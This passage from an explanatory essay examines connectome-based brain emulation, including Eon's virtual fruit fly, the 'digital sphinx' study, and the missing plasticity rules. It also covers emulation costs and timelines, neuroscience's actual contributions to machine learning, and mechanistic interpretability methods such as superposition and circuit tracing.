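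The worm counts heavily against the hope that a wiring diagram and a standard neuron model are enough to emulate a brain. It does not prove that emulation is impossible, and it may be an unusually awkward case, since most of its neurons do not fire spikes.

### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) described the result as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". An accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating.

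The brain in the video came from a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024. It covers nearly all the neurons in the fly's brain, about 140,000, and uses a very simple description of each one, called leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron's voltage V drifts back towards a resting value V₀ while its input I pushes it up or down:

τ dV/dt = (V₀ − V) + I

Here τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The effect of neuron j on neuron i depends on a weight

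w = c × s × n

where n is the number of synapses from j to i on the map, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is a constant. Every connection in the brain has the same c, and it was the only number that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

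Even with so little fitting, the model agreed with experiments in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons, including tests of what happens when researchers silence or activate particular neurons. This is the strongest evidence so far that a wiring diagram captures much of what a brain does. But the tests mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model had no body, so Andregg's "91% behavior accuracy" is a misleading description of the fly in the video.

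Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. It explains how the company joined this brain to a published model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its outputs and moves the body. For example, virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the wiring passes this activity to neurons that trigger grooming.

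In Eon Systems' simulated fly, the legs are moved by controllers that are separate from the brain model and learned by imitating real flies. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and Eon reads only a handful of them. One sets the forward speed and two control turning. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the movement. The simulated fly also has a model of the visual system, but Eon calls its activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

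Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly is "not a full blown copy" (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). He would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a study that the journal *eLife* published in August. They had started it in December, knowing that several groups planned to connect a fly's wiring to a virtual body, and they asked whether the wiring had to come from a fly.

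Brunton's team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a physical model of a fly's body. Information from the fly's senses went into the worm's network, and a separate artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team then trained this artificial network with deep reinforcement learning to make the fly walk.

The fly learned to walk realistically. A worm has no legs and crawls by bending its body, so its wiring did not evolve to coordinate six legs, and the skill came from the training. A few hundred connected neurons turn their inputs into many signals that rise and fall over time, and a trained network can combine these into almost any rhythm. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that other researchers should check whether a randomly connected network could produce the same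 behaviour as their copy.

Probability theory gives a way to say how weak the evidence from lifelike behaviour is. An observation should change the odds that a copy is faithful by the ratio

P(observation | faithful) / P(observation | unfaithful)

If training would make faithful and unfaithful copies alike walk 95 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing a copy walk is no evidence that it is faithful. Now suppose researchers silence the same neuron in the copy and in a real fly. A faithful copy might predict the effect 90 per cent of the time and an unfaithful one 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.8. Ten correct predictions in a row, if independent, would multiply the odds that the copy is faithful by 1.8¹⁰, or about 360.

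By this standard, the walking in Eon's video is almost no evidence that the simulated brain is accurate, because trained controllers produced the steps. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might have done as well. The feeding and grooming are better evidence, because the untrained wiring carried the signal from sensory input to command, and the 2024 study had checked its predictions by silencing neurons in real flies. But the video added little to that study's findings.

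Real wiring may still help a controller to learn. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) trained a controller based on a fly's wiring to move a fly's body, and the controller needed less practice than the networks it was compared with. This suggests that the wiring suits the body, but not that the trained network computes as a fly's brain does. Other researchers have avoided this problem by leaving the wiring untrained, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that a simulated fly keeps its reflexes when engineered parts replace its muscles, but that coordinated movement needs stand-ins.

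### Complete maps and video games

Eon's fly needed borrowed controllers partly because its map covered only the brain. The circuits that drive the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two maps published in 2026 include both the brain and the nerve cord. The first appeared in *Nature* in June, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* says it challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally, because many local circuits share control. A model that replaces those circuits with a trained controller therefore leaves out much of what produces a fly's natural movement.

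The second map, of a male fly, took a decade to make and appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map to date, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Biologists can now look up every neuron that might take part in a behaviour. Previously, according to HHMI Janelia, they had to identify and test circuits one at a time.

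Within days, programmers were using the fruit fly brain map to play video games. Alex Wormuth fed images from the shooting game *Doom* into the simulated fly's sensory neurons and turned the resulting activity into button presses, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). Whenever the player took damage, his program stimulated two dopamine cells as a punishment. Jessica Paquette used the map to control Mario, who jumped around and repeatedly ran into walls. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* lists similar projects for *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

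These projects showed that anyone with programming skills can now download and run a model of a whole insect nervous system, but not that a fly's brain can play *Doom*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how they worked and concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most do not demonstrate a full loop from sensing to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had practised a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring or adjusted the wiring itself, so the original wiring map was irrelevant to the results, much as the worm's wiring was in the sphinx.

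### Why frozen wiring cannot learn

Wormuth's dopamine cells also expose a more serious gap. In a living fly, dopamine from such cells teaches the animal by changing the strength of other connections. A pulse in a simulation has no lasting effect unless a programmer supplies a plasticity rule. A common simplified form is

Δw = η × a × b × d

where Δw is the change in a connection's strength, a and b are the activity of the two neurons it joins, d is the dopamine signal and η sets the speed of learning. In Eon's fly, Δw is always zero. Andregg acknowledges that it has no plasticity and cannot form long-term memories.

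A human brain emulation with fixed synapses could perceive, react and perhaps follow a train of thought, but it would keep no record of this once the neural activity faded. It could not learn a new job or remember yesterday's conversation, so it would not be AGI as most people use the term. Language models also run with fixed weights, but training has prepared them to work that way. A human brain develops with synapses that keep changing, and nobody knows how well it would function if they stopped.

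A better microscope will not reveal the missing rules, because an image captures a synapse at a single moment and making it destroys the tissue. To find the rules, researchers need to see how the same synapse changes over hours or days in a living brain, which they cannot do for many synapses at once. They can measure neurons in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in an animal.

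A copy would also have to account for several kinds of change. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for less than a second after being active, and others for hours. Over days or weeks, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. The slower changes involve gene activity and protein production, which most models leave out. The effects of drugs show how much the details matter. Benzodiazepines, which are prescribed for anxiety, can prevent people from forming new memories while leaving them able to talk.

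Small errors in a rule can also accumulate. If a rule made a connection 1 per cent too strong each day, the connection would be about 38 times too strong after a year (1.01³⁶⁵). Real brains have mechanisms that keep connections within a normal range, but an emulation would have to reproduce those accurately too. An emulation might behave convincingly on its first day and gradually become someone else, or stop working.

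Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning accounts for far more in the mammalian cortex. A successful fly emulation would therefore leave the hardest part of emulating a human brain largely untested.

Still, the rules for how synapses change may be the same in most people, since individuals probably differ much more in their wiring, so researchers might have to find the rules only once. They have started with the elephantnose fish. A team led by Columbia University combined a map of part of its hindbrain with other data to explain how the fish learns to predict its own sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain. But the team had to understand what the circuit was for, and emulation was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

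### Whether emulation would arrive in time

Even a working emulation could come too late to affect how people build AGI. A 2026 memo estimates how long a human emulation would take to develop if AGI already existed, and how much it would cost to run. Its author made many of the calculations with the AI model Claude.

The memo first estimates the time and cost of scanning a human brain. One current expansion-microscopy method images 0.001 cubic millimetres of brain in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so a single microscope would need about 900,000 years. Other microscopes are 56 times faster, which would reduce this to 16,000 years, so 16,000 of them could scan the brain in one year. The scan would cost roughly $4 billion, compared with about $100 billion using electron microscopes. However, the faster microscopes' images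 are not yet detailed enough to trace neurons, so the lower estimate assumes that somebody will combine their speed with the resolution of the slower method.

The memo's estimate for running the copy uses a more detailed neuron model than the Eon fly's. A direct calculation gives 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would require about 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Most synapses are idle at any moment, and a program that skips them needs far less arithmetic, but it must still keep every synapse's state in memory. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips per emulated person, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000.

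That central figure looks slightly optimistic for the H100. The memo's estimate for the synapse data is three to five petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so even three petabytes would fill 37,500 chips unless programmers could compress the data. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 10,400 of them could hold three petabytes.

At $2 an hour per chip, the 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at one to five times human speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Falling chip prices would eventually close the gap with human wages, after at most eight halvings, but they would make the AI models cheaper too.

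According to the memo, a human emulation would probably take at least about a year, even with AGI doing the research. Six months might be possible if every step worked the first time and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment. An AGI could design experiments and trace neurons very quickly, but it could not speed up the biology. Human neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they learn, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers could not go back for a measurement they had missed. They would therefore want to complete a mouse emulation first.

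The search for plasticity rules is the least certain part of this schedule. A million measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, whereas 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. The schedule also assumes that no one invents a way to scan a living brain. Such an invention is unlikely, according to the memo, because petabytes of data would have to leave the skull without harming the tissue.

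If these estimates are roughly right, emulations could not compete with AI for ordinary work. Their main use would be to copy specific people whom others trust, perhaps to supervise AI during a dangerous period. Such a copy would need to learn as the original did and keep the person's values. But Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people rather than reproduce any one person.

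The memo argues that emulation could matter during the arrival of AGI only if governments halted further AI development for long enough to finish an emulation. Suppose that would take 12 months, and that an international halt has a constant risk of collapse and lasts 12 months on average. The chance that the halt lasts long enough is then e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would make the emulation ready about nine days sooner, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

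All of this assumes that AGI comes first. The author expects it within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while even optimistic forecasts put a human emulation in the late 2040s. A long halt in AI development, or an obstacle that kept trained systems from reaching general intelligence, would give emulation more time. Emulation would still need far more money than it has now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it.

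## What brain-derived designs have added to machine learning

Nobody has yet built a useful AI system by emulating a brain or recovering the cortex's learning algorithm, so the evidence on whether studying the brain speeds up AI comes from smaller ideas that researchers borrowed. Hassabis and colleagues trace deep learning and reinforcement learning to neuroscience. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra accepts that many of AI's founding ideas came from attempts to copy the brain. But in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he writes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery".

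### What came from biology and what came from engineering

Four borrowings appear on most lists.

| Idea | Contribution from biology | Contribution from computing and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | Neurons that fire when their input reaches a threshold | Logical analysis (1943), a learning rule (1958), smooth outputs (1980s) |
| Convolutional network | Cells in the visual cortex that respond to small patches of the scene (1959) | A layered network (1980), training by backpropagation (1989) |
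| Experience replay | A theory of how the hippocampus trains the neocortex (1995) | Stored experiences for simulated robots (1992), the Atari player (2013) |
| Attention | Studies of how vision selects one place after another (1980s) | Machine translation (2014), the transformer (2017) |

The artificial neuron has the best claim to a biological origin. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that outputs 1 if

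w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and 0 otherwise, where each x is an input, each w a weight and θ the threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, the unit computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". Even here, ideas went in both directions. Alan Turing's work on computation inspired McCulloch and Pitts, according to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*. Their paper was then the only one that John von Neumann cited in his 1945 plan for the modern computer, as The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out. Engineers later had to give up the threshold. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot tell which way to move its weights.

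Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision after 2012, kept one feature of the visual cortex and contradicted another. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that each cell they recorded in a cat's visual cortex responds to a small region of the scene. The cells differed a good deal, with regions from 4 to 10 degrees across. A convolutional network instead uses groups of identical units, each covering a different place in the image. If 784 units each cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, they would need 19,600 weights in total if each had its own, but identical units can share just 25. This saving, which depends on ignoring the differences between cells, is much of the reason the networks were practical to train.

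The fruit fly's visual system is closer to the engineers' version. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe, whose columns repeat in a regular lattice, as about as literal a convolutional network as biology could provide. Biologists made this comparison decades after engineers had the design. The fly does not seem to learn the optic lobe's connections from what it sees, since rearing flies in darkness barely affects their vision.

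Long-Ji Lin published experience replay in 1992 as a way for simulated robots to learn more from each experience, three years before the theory of the hippocampus to which Hassabis and colleagues trace it. DeepMind's researchers may well have had the hippocampus in mind when they revived the method, but Lin's work shows that engineers could reach the idea without that inspiration.

A stronger example from the same company is elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for reducing catastrophic forgetting. Some neuroscientists think that synapses become harder to change once they store something important. The method imitates this by adding a penalty to the loss on a new task, B:

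L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the pull grows with the weight's distance from that value and its importance to the old task. The method takes the idea of protecting some connections from neuroscience and uses statistics to choose which ones. It reduces forgetting but has not eliminated it.

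Attention in AI has two histories. Some vision networks of the 2010s took a series of glimpses at an image, as primates do, and Hassabis and colleagues reasonably credit biology for them. The attention in language models came from a problem in translation. Early networks had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at every word and calculate how much each one mattered. In the form now used, the network gives each word a score s and converts the scores into weights:

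weight of word i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept this calculation and dropped the recurrent network around it, so that chips could process all the words of a training text at once.

Transformer attention has little in common with attention in the brain. A person attends to a few things and ignores the rest, whereas a standard transformer compares every word with every earlier one. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* says that transformer attention was not derived from the brain circuits involved in human attention. Even Anthony Zador, who argues that AI needs neuroscience, called transformers almost a counter-example in a podcast interview with The Transmitter (2024).

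### Algorithms that came before the brain data

Hassabis and colleagues suggest a second use for neuroscience, which is to check existing methods. If neuroscientists find a known algorithm in the brain, engineers have more reason to keep working on it. Reward-prediction learning is the best example. Rich Sutton published the general method, called temporal-difference learning, in 1988. A system predicts the future reward V from its current situation and learns from the error

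δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose that a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, that the light itself arrives without warning, and that γ is 1. The errors are then as follows.

| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, if no juice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light appears | 0 | +1 | +1 |
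| Juice is due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were given juice after a light came on. The neurons at first fired when the juice arrived, but later fired at the light instead, and paused if the juice failed to arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained these recordings with temporal-difference learning, an algorithm Richard Sutton had published in 1988.

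The algorithm came partly from research on animal behaviour. Sutton and Andrew Barto were trying to explain conditioning, including why an animal that has learned that a bell predicts food will also respond to a light that predicts the bell. They had most of the behavioural data by 1981, but the mathematics took several more years to work out and also drew on control theory. Hassabis and colleagues can credit neuroscience with the algorithm because they define neuroscience to include psychology. But behaviour can be measured without examining the brain, so this success is poor evidence that recording neurons leads to new algorithms.

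Backpropagation has even less basis in brain data. It sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Synapses carry signals mainly in one direction, and neuroscientists know of no return pathway that keeps an exact copy of each connection's strength. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that networks can learn when fixed random weights carry the error back, so the brain might use some approximation of backpropagation. On difficult image-recognition tasks, though, such substitutes have done much worse.

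Some of the people who made backpropagation influential were psychologists who wanted to understand the mind. They persisted with neural networks in the 1980s, when most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols. A commentary listed under The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* argues that citation counts may underestimate this kind of influence from neuroscience, and suggests tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields. The brain's most important contribution may have been to give a few researchers a reason to pursue large networks of simple units.

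### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An experiment can show how well a system would have worked without the idea it took from biology, which a history of the system cannot. In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore company, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network with 27 million parameters. Sapient gave it a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, modelled on the brain's processing at different speeds. Sapient reported that the network scored 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

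ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, which was impressive for its size, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then removed or replaced one part of the model at a time.

- **The two modules.** A standard transformer with the same number of parameters came within about 5 percentage points, although nobody had tuned its settings. The brain-inspired model also used more computing, which may explain some of that gap.
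- **The outer loop.** The model feeds its answer back into itself and improves it. Allowing one such refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score of a single pass.
- **The training puzzles.** Without the 560 additional puzzles, the model still scored 31 per cent after training only on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles. Most of its skill was therefore specific to those puzzles.
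- **Altered copies.** Rotating, flipping and recolouring the puzzles to make more training examples helped a great deal, but 300 versions of each worked nearly as well as the 1,000 that Sapient used.

A later system supports the finding about the modules. The Tiny Recursive Model replaced the pair with a single network of 7 million parameters and did better, scoring 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Its performance also depends on less obvious factors. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that taking a vote among the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added nearly 11 points.

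The outer loop resembles one that engineers had already put around a transformer in the Universal Transformer of 2018, though defenders of brain-inspired design could point out that it is a kind of feedback, which the brain has in abundance. The experiment is good evidence that this particular hierarchy added little. It doesn't test the brain's actual hierarchy, because Sapient's two modules were only loosely analogous to it.

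### Grid cells in trained networks

If optimisation found the brain's solutions by itself, copying the brain would be unnecessary, and comparison with the brain would confirm that the search was on the right track. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind seemed to find an example in 2018. They trained a network to track position by adding up movements, a task called path integration. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to resemble grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations in a hexagonal pattern. An agent using this network navigated virtual mazes well and took shortcuts when they became available.

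*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested how often networks develop grid-like units when trained on path integration, the tracking of position from self-motion. Of more than 11,000 networks, nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about 10 per cent developed anything like a grid. Training networks to output their coordinates did not produce grids, which emerged only when the researchers used the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one location, as the training target and carefully chose the shape of that activity. The activity of real place cells may not have that shape, and the resulting units also lacked important properties of biological grid cells.

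*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already raised a different doubt. It reports grid-like units in a network that navigated by vision alone and had no memory, so it could not have been adding up its movements. Whether the units appeared depended mostly on the size of each training step, and many of their patterns were four-sided.

Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied to the 2022 study that their theory predicts when grids should appear, and that many of the failed networks did not meet its conditions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues tested that theory in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin. The two sides disagree about when grids emerge, but neither disputes that networks can do path integration without them, which matters more for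 anyone building AI. An engineer can build a network that does path integration without copying grid cells, and finding grid-like units in a network does not prove that it uses the brain's method.

### Whether better networks become more like brains

Neuroscientists have also compared whole brain regions this way. They show the same images to a monkey and a network, fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's units, and test the formula on new images. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that networks that recognised objects more accurately also better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. Their best network explained about half of the variation that any model could have explained. This suggested that engineers would discover more of the brain's methods just by improving accuracy.

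In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity to the brain weakened among networks that classified more than about 70 per cent of the images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the link had reversed, with the most accurate networks becoming worse models of the same brain area. These networks relied on different parts of the image from those that drove the neurons. Training them to use the parts that people find informative improved the match, so accurate networks can be more brain-like, but the usual training objective does not make them so.

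The results for language are mixed. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models and found that the better a model predicted the next word, the better it predicted brain activity while people read or listened. Antonello and colleagues (2023) found that predictions of brain scans kept improving as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. However, Oh and Schuler (2023) reported that larger models are worse at predicting which words slow readers down, partly because they predict rare names and terms better than people do.

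High scores in such studies can also be misleading. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike, so if researchers split neighbouring scans between the fitting and test data, a model can score well without capturing anything about language. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple measure of closeness in time outscored the language models when the data were split this way. The vision results are more reliable, and suggest that engineers can keep improving a system after it has stopped becoming more like a brain.

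### Real wiring against shuffled wiring

Connectomes allow a more direct test of whether an animal's wiring helps. Researchers can build a network with that wiring, shuffle the connections, and see whether performance falls. The result depends on the type of shuffle, because a completely random one changes how many connections each neuron has, which can affect performance by itself. A degree-preserving shuffle keeps those numbers fixed by swapping partners, so that connections from A to B and from C to D become A to D and C to B.

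In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), the stricter shuffle removed the connectome's apparent advantage. This held for five shuffled networks, each trained from three different starting points. The real and shuffled networks began with almost the same level of activity, so a difference in scale did not explain the result.

A test of the fly's internal compass gave the real wiring a better chance, because the task was close to what the circuit does in a fly. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes how Yad trained a network of 434 neurons to remember which way the fly was facing. With the real wiring, the typical error was 1.7 degrees, lower than in 29 of 30 random networks and 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones. If the real wiring were no better than a shuffle, it would still rank at least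 this high with probability

(1 + 1)/31 ≈ 0.065 against random wiring, and (6 + 1)/31 ≈ 0.23 against degree-preserving wiring.

Neither result is strong evidence of an advantage, but 30 shuffles are too few to rule out a modest one. In another test, the network had to track the fly's direction as it turned, and every neuron of the type that carries turning signals received the same input. All 30 degree-preserving networks did better than the real wiring.

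A shuffle can also give the comparison network an unfair advantage. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated animals that foraged for food using a simplified fly brain. Standard shuffles sent more than 10 per cent of the smell system's output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the real fly. When Park added this shortcut to the real wiring, the animals foraged better in all ten runs. Rewiring the same connections without creating a shortcut made almost no difference. Heading straight for the smell of food works well in a simple world, but a real fly has to do more than find food.

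Bertamini and his colleagues at Bocconi University studied maps of the human brain, which show connections between regions and not between single neurons. They used a method called reservoir computing, in which a fixed network W turns an input u into complicated activity x, and training adjusts only the readout R that produces the answer y:

x(t+1) = f(Wx(t) + Vu(t)),  y(t) = Rx(t)

Here V carries the input into the network, and f limits the activity. Earlier work had found that human wiring does better than shuffled versions. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026) shows that in adults most of this advantage comes from where the strong and weak connections are, and only a small part from which regions connect. The brain's wiring did no better than an artificial network of the same size and connection strengths, made by joining units in a ring to their neighbours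 and redirecting some links at random.

The main result in favour of copying wiring is the controller that learned to move a fly's body with less practice when it had a fly's wiring. Copied wiring may therefore help when the task and the body both match the animal's. None of these tests has shown a benefit that would carry over to a general-purpose system, but they leave out the brain's own plasticity rules, which may matter more than its wiring.

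### What the loose borrowings leave open

David Sussillo has worked in both neuroscience and AI, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford University. He and 26 others wrote *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards et al., 2022), which described neuroscience as an important driver of AI and said that faster progress would require investment in research combining the two fields. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), Sussillo discussed how the fields have separated and where they might still meet. The magazine's caption gives a more modest forecast than the 2022 paper. It expects AI to help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term.

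Zador's *A critique of pure learning* had made a bolder prediction, that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match human abilities as closely as people want AGI to. The progress of transformers since then makes this hard to defend for intellectual work. It remains more plausible for physical skills, where animals still do many things that robots cannot.

Companies have tried to follow the cortex more closely, with limited success. Vicarious, a Californian start-up, designed a vision system with sideways and feedback connections like those in the visual cortex. In 2017 it reported that the system could read distorted text and needed about 300 times less training data than a competing deep network. This is some of the best evidence that a brain-derived design can improve sample efficiency. The design did not lead to a general system, and Alphabet bought the company in 2022 for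 its robotics business. Numenta, which Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005 to build on his theory of the cortex, has not produced a rival to mainstream networks either.

These companies worked from partial theories, because nobody has had a correct account of how the cortex learns. Even if the cortex contains a much better algorithm, brain-derived designs so far would probably have added about as much as they did, since none of them included it. Their modest results are therefore a reason to doubt that another loose analogy will help much, but only weak evidence against Flourish's bet that the algorithm itself would be worth finding.

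## How far brains and trained networks can be explained

The old objection to copying brains, which favoured designed AI, was that evolution did not select brains for being easy to understand. It applies to trained networks as well, because gradient descent does not select for that either. Yudkowsky and Soares make the point about trained AI themselves. The second chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and their online *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts modern AIs with traditional handcrafted software.

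Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who study trained networks at the AI company Anthropic, also compare them with the products of evolution. They write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that evolution and training algorithms are both fairly simple but produce intricate mechanisms. Anthropic introduces its research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by admitting that nobody really knows how language models work internally.

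### What researchers can measure

Trained networks may still be easier to explain than brains, because researchers can examine them far more thoroughly.

| What a researcher might want | In a living brain | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The activity of every unit | About half of a worm's neurons, or most of a young zebrafish's at low speed | All of it, exactly |
| Every connection | Only by preserving and imaging a dead brain | A complete list of weights |
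| The same moment again | Never exactly, because the brain has changed | As many times as needed |
| A change to one part | Possible for some cells, often with side effects | Possible for any weight or unit, and easy to undo |
| A record of learning | Scattered observations | Saved copies from throughout training |

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, repeat and alter a language model's training and internal operations in a way that is impossible with brains. This requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can study models with downloadable weights but cannot examine the internals of the leading closed models. Anthropic released software for tracing the computations of models with downloadable weights in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

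Trained networks are easier to inspect than living brains, but they would not be easier to inspect than brain-based machines. An emulation or a brain-like AGI would also run on a computer, so its owners could read and alter any part of it and repeat any run. Poor access to living brains slows the research needed to build such a machine, but would not make the finished machine harder to inspect.

Having complete access to a system is not the same as being able to explain it. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor in a microprocessor, and their methods still did not reveal how it worked. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) raises the same problem for artificial networks, where people can know every connection, how each unit behaves, the learning rule and every training example, and still be unsure what would count as understanding the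 network.

### From neurons to features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. Artificial neurons are often hard to interpret individually because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

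Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and usually only one concept is present at a time. The network could represent each concept as a different direction of activity: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but anyone who knows the directions can score each concept by multiplying the activity by its direction, neuron by neuron, and adding the results. If the activity is (−0.5, 0.87), the scores are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Only the second is above zero, so the second concept is present.

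Nobody knows in advance which directions in a real model represent concepts, so researchers train another network to find them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this and then trace how the concepts affect one another.

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record what goes into and comes out of its MLP layers, the parts that process each position in the text separately.
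2. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict those outputs using millions of new units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time.
3. They look at the passages that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
4. They substitute the features for the MLP layers. For each prompt, they add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information between words.
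5. They draw an attribution graph, which has a node for each active feature and an arrow for each effect of one feature on another.
6. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation.
7. They group features with related meanings, then suppress or boost a group in the original model to check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

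In the second step, the transcoder learns by minimising

Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ Σ tanh(c · dᵢ · aᵢ)

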